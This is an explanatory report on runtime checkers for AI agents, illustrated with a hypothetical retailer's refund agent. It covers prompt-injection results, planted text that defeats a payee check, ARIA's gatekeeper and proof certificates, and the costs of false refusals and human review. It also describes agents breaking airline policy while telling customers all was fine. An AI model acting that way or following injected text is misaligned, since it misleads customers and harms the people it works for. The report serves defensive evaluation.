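A checker that flags 29.3 per cent of ordinary runs would be very hard to use in practice. If one run in a hundred were an attack, about 1 alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues say the general rules are suitable for selecting cases for human review, not for automatic blocking. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7 per cent.

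The poor precision came mainly from the recordings. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains did. Neither set had real timestamps. In a recording without an approval, a rule that forbids transfers without earlier approval flags every transfer, legitimate or not, and a simple list of risky words would do as well. Better record-keeping couldn't fix this in AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and never gets a chance to approve what the agent proposes.

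For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policies require confirmation before changes. In 52.5 per cent of them, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. The benchmark contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well they are detected. The researchers propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after. Larkfield could log all twelve from its first day. Without them, it couldn't test a history rule on its own past refunds.

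The rules did better when the recordings contained the history they needed. For banking, the researchers wrote:

transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)

The agent may pay a recipient only if that recipient appeared earlier as a party in the account's records. This rule raised alarms on 24 per cent of ordinary banking runs, compared with 44 per cent when every transfer without an approval was flagged, but detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. There were only 25 ordinary banking runs with GPT-4o, but the same improvement appeared in a pool of 700 runs from many models.

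This rule works only if the history is genuine. The first version of the check could treat text planted by an outsider as an account record, and in a test such text defeated the check in 94 per cent of the banking runs it had flagged. The researchers then changed the check to accept a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup that the agent had really made. The planted text no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The two versions gave the same results on clean data, so a company that tested only on its ordinary traffic would have had no reason to prefer the safe one.

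VeriMon, one version of the monitoring software, has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and it flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. The proof covers whether the software evaluates a rule correctly on a given log, but not the step that produces the log. That step sorted tools into classes by looking for words in their names. It initially searched for "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The detection results are measured rather than proved, and they come only from recordings. An agent might well try something else after a refusal, which the recordings could not capture.

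### Tracking where data came from

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues that divides an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no access to tools. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where every value came from, and applies rules to those sources before each tool call.

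For a refund, the plan might be to read the complaint, look up the order and pay the price back to the original card. The quarantined model could extract the order number from the complaint. A different card number in the damage report couldn't change the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the report. Even if that card number became an argument of the refund call, its label would show that it came from the report, and a rule could block the call.

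This structure provides the protection, so neither model has to recognise an attack. But the interpreter must be correct, and the rules must forbid the right flows of data. The structure also doesn't prevent the quarantined model from misreading its input. If that model returns order 4471 from a complaint about order 4417, the value is wrong even though its label is accurate.

How much work a CaMeL agent gets done is an empirical matter, and the accounts conflict. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Zhang and colleagues, who adapted CaMeL for their own comparison, found that it completed very few tasks. Their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent were:

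| Checker | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL (adapted) | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Completion figures are for tasks without an attack. CaMeL's low score on AgentDyn is partly expected, because those tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading other people's instructions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. But it scored exactly zero, as it did with the other three models, and that may be partly due to the adaptation. The people who ran the comparison had built one of the competitors and tuned its rules on half of the same benchmark. Even so, Progent completed more AgentDojo tasks than ActGov here, though attacks on it succeeded slightly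 more often. Buyers would do better to test each design on their own tasks than to rely on either account of CaMeL.

Figures from different papers are even harder to compare because the models and attacks differed. Without any checker, 39.9 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in the tests of Shi and colleagues, 28.9 per cent in the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues used, and 3.1 to 6.9 per cent in the tests of Zhang and colleagues. A claim that a checker reduced the success rate to 1 per cent therefore means little without the starting rate.

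### Judgement by another language model

These designs do little for a customer whose valid complaint the agent mishandles without proposing a forbidden call. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) try to cover such cases in *POLICYGUIDE* by having a second language model supervise the whole conversation. A language model first converts the company's written policy into a flow chart, and people check the result. Before the agent replies to the customer, the supervising model determines which step each request has reached and sends the agent a message about the first missing step. For a complaint about a broken chair, that step might be checking the delivery date before discussing money. Ordinary software stores each request's position in the chart, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it.

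Kang and colleagues assume that the supervisor's judgements are always right and that the agent can't override them. They prove that the conversation is then certain to follow the procedure if and only if the supervisor acts before every step at which the agent could first go wrong. A checker that examines only refund calls doesn't meet this condition if the agent can go wrong earlier, for instance by telling a customer that she isn't eligible.

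PolicyGuide is not the ideal supervisor that the theorem describes. Its judgements come from a language model and may be wrong. It removes the agent's first unauthorised change and explains what is missing, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. If the supervisor crashes, the agent carries on without it. Kang and colleagues describe the system as an aid rather than a guarantee, and say it shouldn't be the only control on high-stakes actions.

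The results are still encouraging. The researchers used simulated customers in three industries and counted a task as done only if the agent completed it in all four attempts. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and supervisor, the average success rate rose from 42 to 62 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement in the telecom tasks, from 19 to 61 per cent, seems to come from help with long troubleshooting procedures. In retail, the closest match to Larkfield, the rise from 59.6 to 61.4 per cent was not statistically significant. Putting the flow chart in the agent's own prompt was much less effective, and it made the agent worse on the retail tasks.

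PolicyGuide was also tested against customers who lied about their eligibility, an attack that ActGov is open to because it trusts the user. The customers succeeded in 8.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent without a supervisor and 12.5 per cent with an earlier checker from the same group. The test had 20 tasks with four attempts each, so PolicyGuide stopped about three more attempts than the earlier checker. One likely reason for the low figure is that the supervisor accepts a claim of eligibility only when a tool confirms it. Larkfield could write that requirement as an ordinary rule for its refund tool and keep the language model for the parts of the conversation that rules can't cover.

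### The action as written and the right action

A call can pass every rule and still go wrong, because it doesn't do what its text suggests. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In a clean failure, the action doesn't take effect and the agent receives an error it can respond to. In a silent failure, the action takes effect on the wrong thing without raising an error.

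The examples are shell commands and edits to program files. For commands, the checker tests whether the text is well formed, whether the named program exists, and whether the program accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the valid ones. The first two tests alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from the test of options, because the checker took its lists of options from help pages, some of which were incomplete. When the checker did not judge the most ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7 per cent and it caught just as many errors.

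The results for edits depended on how each edit identified its target. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 is correct only while the file stays the same. After Althoubi shifted the file by a single line, 99.1 per cent of such edits silently damaged it. Under a strict policy, edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never caused silent damage, because they failed when the text didn't match. A more flexible method, which tolerated small differences but refused doubtful matches, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It also refused many valid edits, completing 51 per cent of the simple edits to altered files, compared with 98 per cent for a more permissive method.

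Larkfield can apply this to its refund tool. "Refund item 2 of order 4417" identifies the item by its position, so if a clerk removes the first item while the agent is composing its reply, item 2 may now be a sofa instead of a chair. "Refund the oak dining chair, $430, order 4417" includes the item's name and price, so software can compare them with the order and reject the request if they don't match. This takes almost no work, and any model that can fill in the extra fields can use it.

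Althoubi assumes that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to get past the check, and he created the errors himself. The small sample of real model output, 42 commands and 9 edits, contained no errors, so the study doesn't show how often silent failures happen in practice. He also states that the method tests only whether an action can be carried out as written, so a valid command may still do harm.

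The refund for the oak chair would be wrong if the customer had broken the chair herself, even if it matched the order exactly, went to the card she named, stayed within every limit and followed each step of Larkfield's procedure. The tool call contains no information about how the chair was damaged, so Larkfield needs other evidence, such as a photograph checked by a clerk who knows what damage in transit looks like.

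## ARIA's gatekeeper and its dependence on a model of the world

ARIA, the British research agency, planned a checker that would judge an AI system by the effects of its actions on people and things, as well as the requests it sends. This gatekeeper would need a world model of everything relevant that the system could affect. In 2024 ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme, now backed by £59 million, to show that gatekeepers could work. It has since redirected the programme towards cybersecurity and general tools for proving things about software and machines.

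### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out the general design, which includes a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence, which other people can check, that the AI system meets the specification within the world model.

Suppose a neural network controls the batteries on an electricity grid. The world model might describe demand, sunshine, the batteries and the capacity of each power line. The specification might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a hospital loses power because of the neural network. The verifier has to show that the neural network stays within that limit. The shields from safe reinforcement learning have the same three parts, but a computer can go through their models state by state. A grid has too many continuously changing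 quantities for that.

Dalrymple was also the first director of ARIA's programme. In its first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that tests can't support a claim of this kind. An evaluator can ask a model only a finite number of questions. A bad answer reveals a problem, but good answers give little confidence about other prompts, or about software that calls the model repeatedly in complicated ways. Skilled people who try to provoke failures can't try everything either. Dalrymple wanted to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour for every starting condition in an infinite family.

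Such a bound has to account for two kinds of uncertainty. The grid's operator can estimate the probability of a cloudy afternoon from weather records, but nobody can sensibly assign a probability to sabotage of a particular power line, so the bound has to hold whether or not the sabotage happens. Dalrymple wanted one mathematical language that could express both kinds of uncertainty.

In a revision of the thesis, Dalrymple widened the plan so that the bound can come from an estimate instead of a proof. The estimate must be certain to approach the right answer as computing time increases, and an adversarial search for bad cases must accompany it. The estimate may still be wrong by an unknown amount when somebody has to act on it. A buyer offered a "quantitative safety guarantee" should therefore ask whether it is a proved limit or an estimate.

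### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. In simplified form:

P(injured if the AI acts, and uninjured if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability. Imagine 10,000 equally likely versions of next year's weather, demand and breakdowns. A hospital loses power in 10 of them if the AI does nothing, and in 6 if the AI runs the batteries. Of those 6, 4 are among the original 10 and 2 are new. The probability in the formula covers only the 2 new outages, which the AI caused, so it is 0.02 per cent. If ε is 0.01 per cent, the gatekeeper has to reject this controller, although hospitals would be safer with it.

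An AI that does nothing always satisfies the formula, because nobody can be both injured and uninjured in the same circumstances. If Larkfield adopted such a specification, its agent's failure to help a customer with a broken chair would not count as harm.

This specification could also weaken as people come to depend on the AI. While human operators are still on duty, they would take over if the AI did nothing, and the hospital would usually keep its power. Ten years after the last operator has retired, doing nothing might mean a blackout. The same formula would then permit much more, because hardly any injury the AI caused would count if the victim would probably have been injured anyway. The specification can avoid this by comparing the AI with a particular backup controller instead of with inaction.

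### Proof certificates

Finding a proof about a neural network on a power grid may take an enormous search. Dalrymple wanted AI systems to do this search without anyone having to trust them. Each system would have to supply a proof certificate, which contains enough information for a simple, formally verified program to check the claim.

A small example shows why checking can be so much easier than searching. Suppose a grid is short of x megawatts. Each minute the shortfall is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 megawatt. The emergency ends if the shortfall reaches zero, and there is a blackout if it reaches 100. An AI proposes this certificate:

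B(x) = x/100

The checker has to confirm three facts:

- B is never negative.
- The average value of B one minute later is never higher than its value now.
- B is at least 1 whenever there is a blackout.

By a standard theorem, the probability of a blackout is then no higher than the starting value of B. If the grid starts 2 megawatts short, the probability is at most 2 per cent.

The checker does the same work whether a mathematician or an untrustworthy AI proposed the function. If the AI proposes a function whose average rises, the checker rejects it, and the only loss is computing time. Mathematicians call a function whose average does not rise a supermartingale. One of the 22 theory projects in ARIA's *Funded projects*, at the University of Birmingham, is about certificates of this kind.

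The certificate covers only the grid in the model. If one power station's failure makes the next more likely, the shortfall may rise more often than it falls, and the true risk may be far above 2 per cent. The checker would still accept B, because it checks B only against the model.

The network in the proof may also differ from the program that runs. One "stretch goal" Dalrymple listed was a way to turn a verified network into software that very probably computes the same function. Cedar has the same kind of problem.

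Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, that someone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe it is about the system they are using. If Larkfield's vendor supplied a valid certificate for one version of its model and then quietly switched to another, the certificate would still pass every check.

### Why the plan was only partly a wrapper

The first thesis described a complete way of building and deploying an AI system:

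1. Adapted copies of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, help experts write the world model and the specification. People audit both.
2. Other copies search for proofs, and the verified program checks their certificates.
3. A training process turns another copy into a controller that is easier to verify, for example by removing parts of the network or training a smaller one to imitate it.
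4. The controller goes to work with a backup that takes over when verification fails. Monitors compare incoming data with the world model.

Only the last step resembles wrapping. Dalrymple's examples of methods for it include black-box Simplex and the probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues. Such checks could leave an existing model unchanged. Dalrymple also thought them useful for controllers with proofs, because a monitor might detect the real grid departing from the modelled one.

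But he was critical of safety techniques that try to "keep the structure and interface of pretrained frontier AI models intact". He accepted that they have some benefit but argued that nobody can rely on them, even in combination. He mainly meant evaluations and red-teaming, not verified checkers. Even so, his own plan involved making several copies of a frontier model and retraining each one.

Larkfield can't do that because it rents access to its model and has no copy of the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. A vendor might offer to retrain the model on Larkfield's examples, but Larkfield still couldn't remove parts of the network or prove anything about the weights. It could download an open-weight model, but then it would have to replace the model it was trying to keep.

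In Dalrymple's plan, the finished controllers would also be special-purpose, with guarantees over a limited period. A verified battery controller might manage a battery very well, but it couldn't handle other tasks, such as answering customers' letters. An organisation with a general-purpose model that is hard to replace could use the first thesis's runtime checks and its way of writing specifications about consequences. For everything else, it would need the vendor's cooperation or a new model.

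### The economic argument for cooperation

ARIA had a larger aim than safer power grids. Dalrymple hoped that companies or countries competing to build powerful AI would agree to use it only inside systems with safety guarantees until the most dangerous period was over. He thought such an agreement could be rational if that period lasted less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems produced more than 5 per cent of the value that unconstrained AI would.

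An appendix to the thesis supports this with a game between two players. Each chooses either safeguarded or mainstream AI. Let T be the number of years of restriction and s the share of unconstrained AI's value that safeguarded systems yield during those years. Afterwards, the players get the full value. The share they keep overall is:

V = γ^T + s(1 − γ^T), where γ = 1/1.0533

The factor γ makes later income worth less than earlier income. Dalrymple based it on the US central bank's interest rate at the time, 5.33 per cent. With T = 10 and s = 16.9 per cent, the formula gives V = 66 per cent, which matches the value in the appendix.

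Suppose an accident is worth 0 to both players and winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1. Dalrymple treats even odds of an accident as the least confident assumption. If one player cooperates and the other races, the racer almost always wins but has a 50 per cent chance of an accident, so racing is worth about 0.5. If both cooperate and safeguarded systems almost never cause accidents, each gets about V. A player who expects the other to cooperate should therefore cooperate too if V is above about 0.5.

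| Case | Years of restriction | Value in the meantime | Overall value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Dalrymple thought people saw it in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| The limits stated in the thesis | 15 | 5% | 49% |
| No income from safeguarded AI | 13 | 0% | 51% |
| How he hoped people would see it after the programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |

If both players race, each wins half the time and half of all races end in an accident, so each gets a little over 25 per cent. At 23 per cent, both would prefer racing over an agreement. Between those two thresholds, both would do better with an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it.

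According to the description of the thesis's chart, cooperation is rational when the wait is 14 years or less and yearly income in the meantime is 50 per cent or more of the full value. These conditions can't both be necessary, because the chart's rational region includes Dalrymple's hoped-for case of 13 years and 6 per cent. The 14 years and 50 per cent make sense as the ends of one curve. The players can wait slightly more than 13 years with no income in the meantime, and as long as necessary if they receive half the full value each year.

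So the 5 per cent matters much less than it seems. At 15 years, it raises the overall value from 46 to 49 per cent, still just below the threshold. Shortening the period by two years would raise the value more, even if safeguarded AI contributes nothing.

The assumption about accidents matters most. If the players think that mainstream AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an accident, racing is worth about 90 per cent of the full value, and they would wait only about two years if they received 5 per cent of the value in the meantime. More patient players would wait longer. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, which Dalrymple uses in a separate calculation, waiting 15 years while receiving that 5 per cent would preserve 87 per cent of the value.

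Even above the threshold, cooperation isn't certain. A player who expects the other to race will usually race too, because cooperating alone means almost certain defeat. Each therefore needs assurance that the other will cooperate. Dalrymple hoped that certificates would provide some, since rivals could check proofs that each other's systems met agreed standards. But a certificate for one system doesn't show that its owner isn't secretly running another, so an agreement would also need inspections or some other way to detect hidden systems.

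### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had reserved £18 million for the machine-learning part of the plan, including the training of verifiable controllers. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, one organisation would receive it all, and applications were due by 1 October 2025. Up to five teams had already received funding to prepare full proposals.

In November, ARIA announced that it had stopped the competition. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that he would probably not have chosen a winner. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed, so a team dedicated to developing them seemed much less valuable. ARIA cancelled this work before the main grant began, so the cancellation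 is not evidence that verifiable controllers are impossible to train.

A Google DeepMind project has since provided some support for Dalrymple's forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how DeepMind's AI agents and researchers verified encryption code from the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof to connect the compiled program's instructions to a formal description of the processor, and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the project took four weeks, and quotes one of the researchers as saying that the method was still a long way from covering the world's software.

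This supports the part of the forecast about proofs. The people who design a processor decide what each instruction should do, so the agents could start from a precise description of their "world". Nobody has an equally precise description of a supply chain or a refund department.

ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for applications in physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a restricted way of deploying AI that would be much safer than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restricts only the AI system behind it, so if anyone can download a similarly capable model, the people most likely to misuse it can run it without a gatekeeper.

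Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the second thesis, published in May 2026, she wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand attacks and accidents, starting with cybersecurity. The £18 million went to tools that let many AI agents write models and proofs and let people audit them.

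The programme hasn't entirely dropped the gatekeeper. Ammann still describes possible systems in which one certificate covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. But the programme no longer depends on persuading competing developers to put all their powerful AI inside such systems.

### From supply chains to secure software

The first application teams started with physical systems and services. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams across Britain, two of them led from Oxford. In their phase of the programme, the teams were to work out requirements and draft models by hand before the main tools were ready.

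A team called SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of their processes, and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. ARIA reports that the team is working with industrial partners to build and test systems. This is useful preparation, and it shows how much human effort a world model takes before any proof can begin. Neither ARIA's account of SAILS nor its description of the wider programme includes a gatekeeper in production use, so it seems that none has reached that stage.

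ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for cybersecurity teams, builders work in eight-week cycles. They must support the main security properties of their software with machine-checked proofs and state clearly which attacks and assumptions the proofs cover. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts each team's award at £2.5 million to £3.5 million and adds that a separate team will attack the products with AI tools.

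The work on containing agents, which means restricting the files, programs and network connections they can reach, is the most relevant to someone putting a checker around a model that is hard to replace. A proof might show that an agent can reach Larkfield's payment system only through the refund checker. That would establish Anderson's condition on access, which a checker for tool calls normally has to assume.

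Containment would also suit a rented model better than the original gatekeeper would, because Larkfield would need neither the model's weights nor a theory of how customers behave. The proof would depend on a model of the computer, the operating system and the network, all of which engineers designed. It would not show that any particular refund was right, because a contained agent can still send a bad request through the permitted route.

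Proofs about such components have a good precedent in HACMS, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA used formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. She also says that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. The new projects partly test whether AI changes that.

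### How much of the world a model has to cover

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs will not give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and applies to people, machines or microbes only as far as the symbols describe them correctly. Some of the most feared AI threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems that Dickson considered far too complex to model in enough detail. He also doubted that anyone could measure their starting conditions precisely enough, or that AI would help with these problems in time.

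Supporters of gatekeepers can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact. Dalrymple wanted to model only the aspects of the world relevant to a task. ARIA asks its theory teams for languages that can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. A sound over-approximation includes everything the system can do, and usually some things it can't. The vehicle model that covered both prompt and delayed brakes is an example.

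This is a strong answer for grids and vehicles, but a weaker one for systems that people understand less well. Each extra possibility in the model makes the proof harder or the permitted behaviour more cautious. Suppose an AI proposes experiments on viruses, and nobody knows which mutations would make a virus more dangerous. A model in which any mutation could have any effect certainly includes the truth. But in that model every experiment could also cause a disaster, so the gatekeeper would have to forbid them all.

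Monitoring helps if it reveals a mismatch between the model and reality before harm occurs. A grid operator may notice unexpected demand hours before a blackout and switch to the backup. But a laboratory might not discover that its model of a virus was wrong until people had caught the virus.

For early applications, Dalrymple avoided the hardest cases. He looked for areas that scientists already understood in principle and could measure in detail, and where small errors in the starting conditions would not ruin every prediction. Ideally, the difficulty would be that "there's just a lot of moving parts", as in electricity grids and telephone networks. A gatekeeper that worked on them would have been a major achievement, but we would have learned little from it about whether anyone can model the systems that worried Dickson. The list of candidate areas did include infectious disease, though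 mainly to support human decisions.

The second thesis is closer to Dickson on this point. For fields such as epidemiology, climate science and economics, Ammann wants scientific models that are easier to inspect and combine, rather than AI systems that act on their own with a certificate. She suggests that verification in these fields may have to test models for consistency instead of correctness, though a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how the disease spreads.

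Larkfield has both kinds of system. Its engineers could model the order database, the payment software and the delays between them, then prove that no sequence of requests leads to two payments for the same chair. They could also model customers as able to send any message, true or false, and prove a limit on the company's total losses. But in that model an honest customer and a liar can send the same complaint and photograph, so no proof could show that the refunds go to the people whose chairs arrived broken.

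## Measuring what the checker costs

Larkfield's checker would refuse some valid refunds, slow the agent down and use extra computing time. Clerks would have to review what it blocks, and somebody would have to write and update the rules. Larkfield can measure all five of these drawbacks fairly well, but the harm that the rules miss is much harder to measure, so a checker can appear to improve while preventing less harm.

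### Comparing runs with and without the checker

The basic method is to run the same model on the same tasks with the checker and without it, and compare the results.

| Cost | What to measure |
|---|---|
| False refusals | Share of acceptable actions blocked, and the change in tasks completed |
| Delay | Extra time per task, including retries and waiting for a clerk |
| Computation | Extra computing fees, including the agent's own retries |
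| Human review | Number of reviews, minutes per review, and share of planted bad cases caught |
| Rules | Staff hours to write, test and correct rules |

Larkfield should count wrongly blocked actions and failed tasks separately, because a wrong block doesn't always make the task fail. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a checker for programming agents in which a language model judges requests to the operating system. The checker wrongly blocked something in 3.42 per cent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 per cent of harmless calls failed, because most programs could handle the refusal. In the same tests, fixed rules written in AgentSpec made 25.87 per cent of harmless calls fail, mainly because one rule refused every use of Python. The share of tasks completed fell from 71 to 64 per cent. Joos and Pradel had adapted those rules to a different kind of agent, so the comparison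 may be unfair to AgentSpec.

Small differences in task completion may be due to chance. Another checker in these tests blocked nothing when there was no attack, yet the agent completed 75 per cent of tasks with it and 71 per cent without it. With 85 tasks, Larkfield should ignore a difference of that size unless it persists over repeated runs.

The comparison also needs a placebo, because a second try may help an agent whatever the reason for the rejection. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a checker that combines ordinary code with a model that answers yes-or-no questions. As a placebo, the researchers used a control that rejected every proposed change once, right or wrong. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs was 26 per cent without a checker, 28 per cent with the control and 40 per cent with JevAct. With the open model gpt-oss-120b,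 the control and JevAct both raised the share from 32 to 42 per cent. A company using that model might get the same benefit by rejecting every change once, without writing any rules.

Poorly written rules mainly cause false refusals. Zhang and colleagues' agent completed 60 per cent of ordinary AgentDyn tasks with rules that people had reviewed. When a language model wrote the rules from fewer examples and without human review, the agent completed 28 to 53 per cent, depending on the model. In every case, under 1 per cent of attacks succeeded, so a company that tested only against attacks would not have noticed which rules were bad.

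### Ten thousand proposed actions a day

Suppose Larkfield has grown and its agent now proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The checker's rules cover 95 of the harmful ones. The checker also blocks 2 per cent of the 9,900 acceptable actions, or 198 actions. Clerks in Larkfield's British office review all 293 blocked actions at £3 each, which costs £879 a day. About 32 per cent of the blocks are correct.

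| Case | Harmful actions blocked | Acceptable actions blocked | Daily review cost | Share of blocks that are correct | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 95 | 198 | £879 | 32% | 5 |
| Half the false refusals | 95 | 99 | £582 | 49% | 5 |
| Twice the specification gap | 90 | 198 | £864 | 31% | 10 |

Verification guarantees that the checker blocks the 95 harmful actions its rules cover, provided it receives true facts, but doesn't help with the other 5. If a bug in an unverified checker let through one in a hundred of the harmful actions its rules covered, a proof would prevent about one harmful action a day at Larkfield, while closing the specification gap would prevent five.

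Halving the false refusals saves £297 a day and may not take much work. At first, JevAct's code checks wrongly flagged 11.3 per cent of correct airline changes. The researchers showed a language model up to 16 flagged calls and asked it to fix any mistakes in the code, which cut the rate to 1.4 per cent on tasks not used for the fixes.

Doubling the specification gap cuts the review bill by £15, because clerks have five fewer actions to review. The share of correct blocks hardly changes. No one could tell from Larkfield's daily figures that twice as many harmful actions were getting through.

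To find the harmful actions that the checker missed, Larkfield would have to examine the actions that the checker allowed. There are 9,707 of these a day, of which 5 are harmful. If clerks checked a random 1,000 of them, at a cost of £3,000, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the 5. Larkfield already gets an accurate count of false refusals from reviewing blocked actions, but even a rough estimate of the number of misses would be expensive.

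The assumed gap of 5 per cent may also be optimistic. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect airline calls passed every question derived from the airline's policy. The questions covered the policy, but many calls were wrong because they weren't what the customer had asked for. Some of those mistakes may be minor. But if Larkfield's rules missed 42 of every 100 harmful actions, the review bill would fall to £768.

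### What reviewers catch

The £879 buys protection only if the clerks reject the harmful actions that the checker sends them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and approved or refused the commands it proposed. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

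If Larkfield's clerks did as badly as the testers, they would approve about 82 of the 95 harmful actions that the checker had blocked. They would probably do better, because about a third of the actions in their queue are harmful, while the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such approvals with its own automatic checker, a language model that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, Larkfield could use the same method by putting known-bad refunds in the clerks' queue and counting how many they approve.

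### Simple checks that raised task success

Checkers often reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. ActGov did so in most tests, and CaMeL completed very few tasks in one comparison. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that simple checks can help agents complete more tasks.

The researchers used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to change or cancel bookings. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the written policy forbids. The benchmark judges each attempt mainly by the final state of the database. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 78 per cent of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. For example, the agent might cancel a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation and tell the customer that everything was fine.

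The researchers wrote four checks as short Python functions. One blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, and another blocks incorrect baggage charges. The third prevents changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth prevents the agent from changing a record it hasn't read. When a check rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The checks use no language model and have no access to the benchmark's answers.

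Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42 per cent. A second experiment, with 15 new attempts at each task, produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. The smaller gain on the other tasks could be chance.

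The checks worked because blocking the forbidden change gave the agent a chance to finish correctly. They were especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

The researchers then compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task:

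| Check | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read the record first | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check blocked 40 acceptable changes while stopping 2 bad ones. Because it is deterministic, it would make the same mistakes if given the same changes again. If the fault is in the rule, a proof that the code follows the rule would guarantee the 40 wrong refusals along with the 2 correct ones.

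The evidence that the five checks together helped is stronger than the evidence about which one was responsible. The researchers credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the improvement, but removing it from the set lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points, even the passenger check, which had made no mistakes.

Blocking an action also didn't always keep the task from failing. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. The researchers also wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks. They didn't use a placebo, so part of the gain may have come from the second try or the explanation.

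### When that result should carry over

The result depends on three conditions. The tools must silently accept forbidden actions, software must be able to apply the rule using the database and the proposed call, and the agent must try to break the rule.

In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Adding checks lowered success from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent. The drop could be chance, though a mistake in one check explained much of it. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, a check for nonexistent tools or arguments blocked nothing in 200 tasks. When the researchers selected eight airline tasks with many errors the checks could catch, the gain was 30 points, a figure that a vendor could report accurately while badly misleading a buyer.

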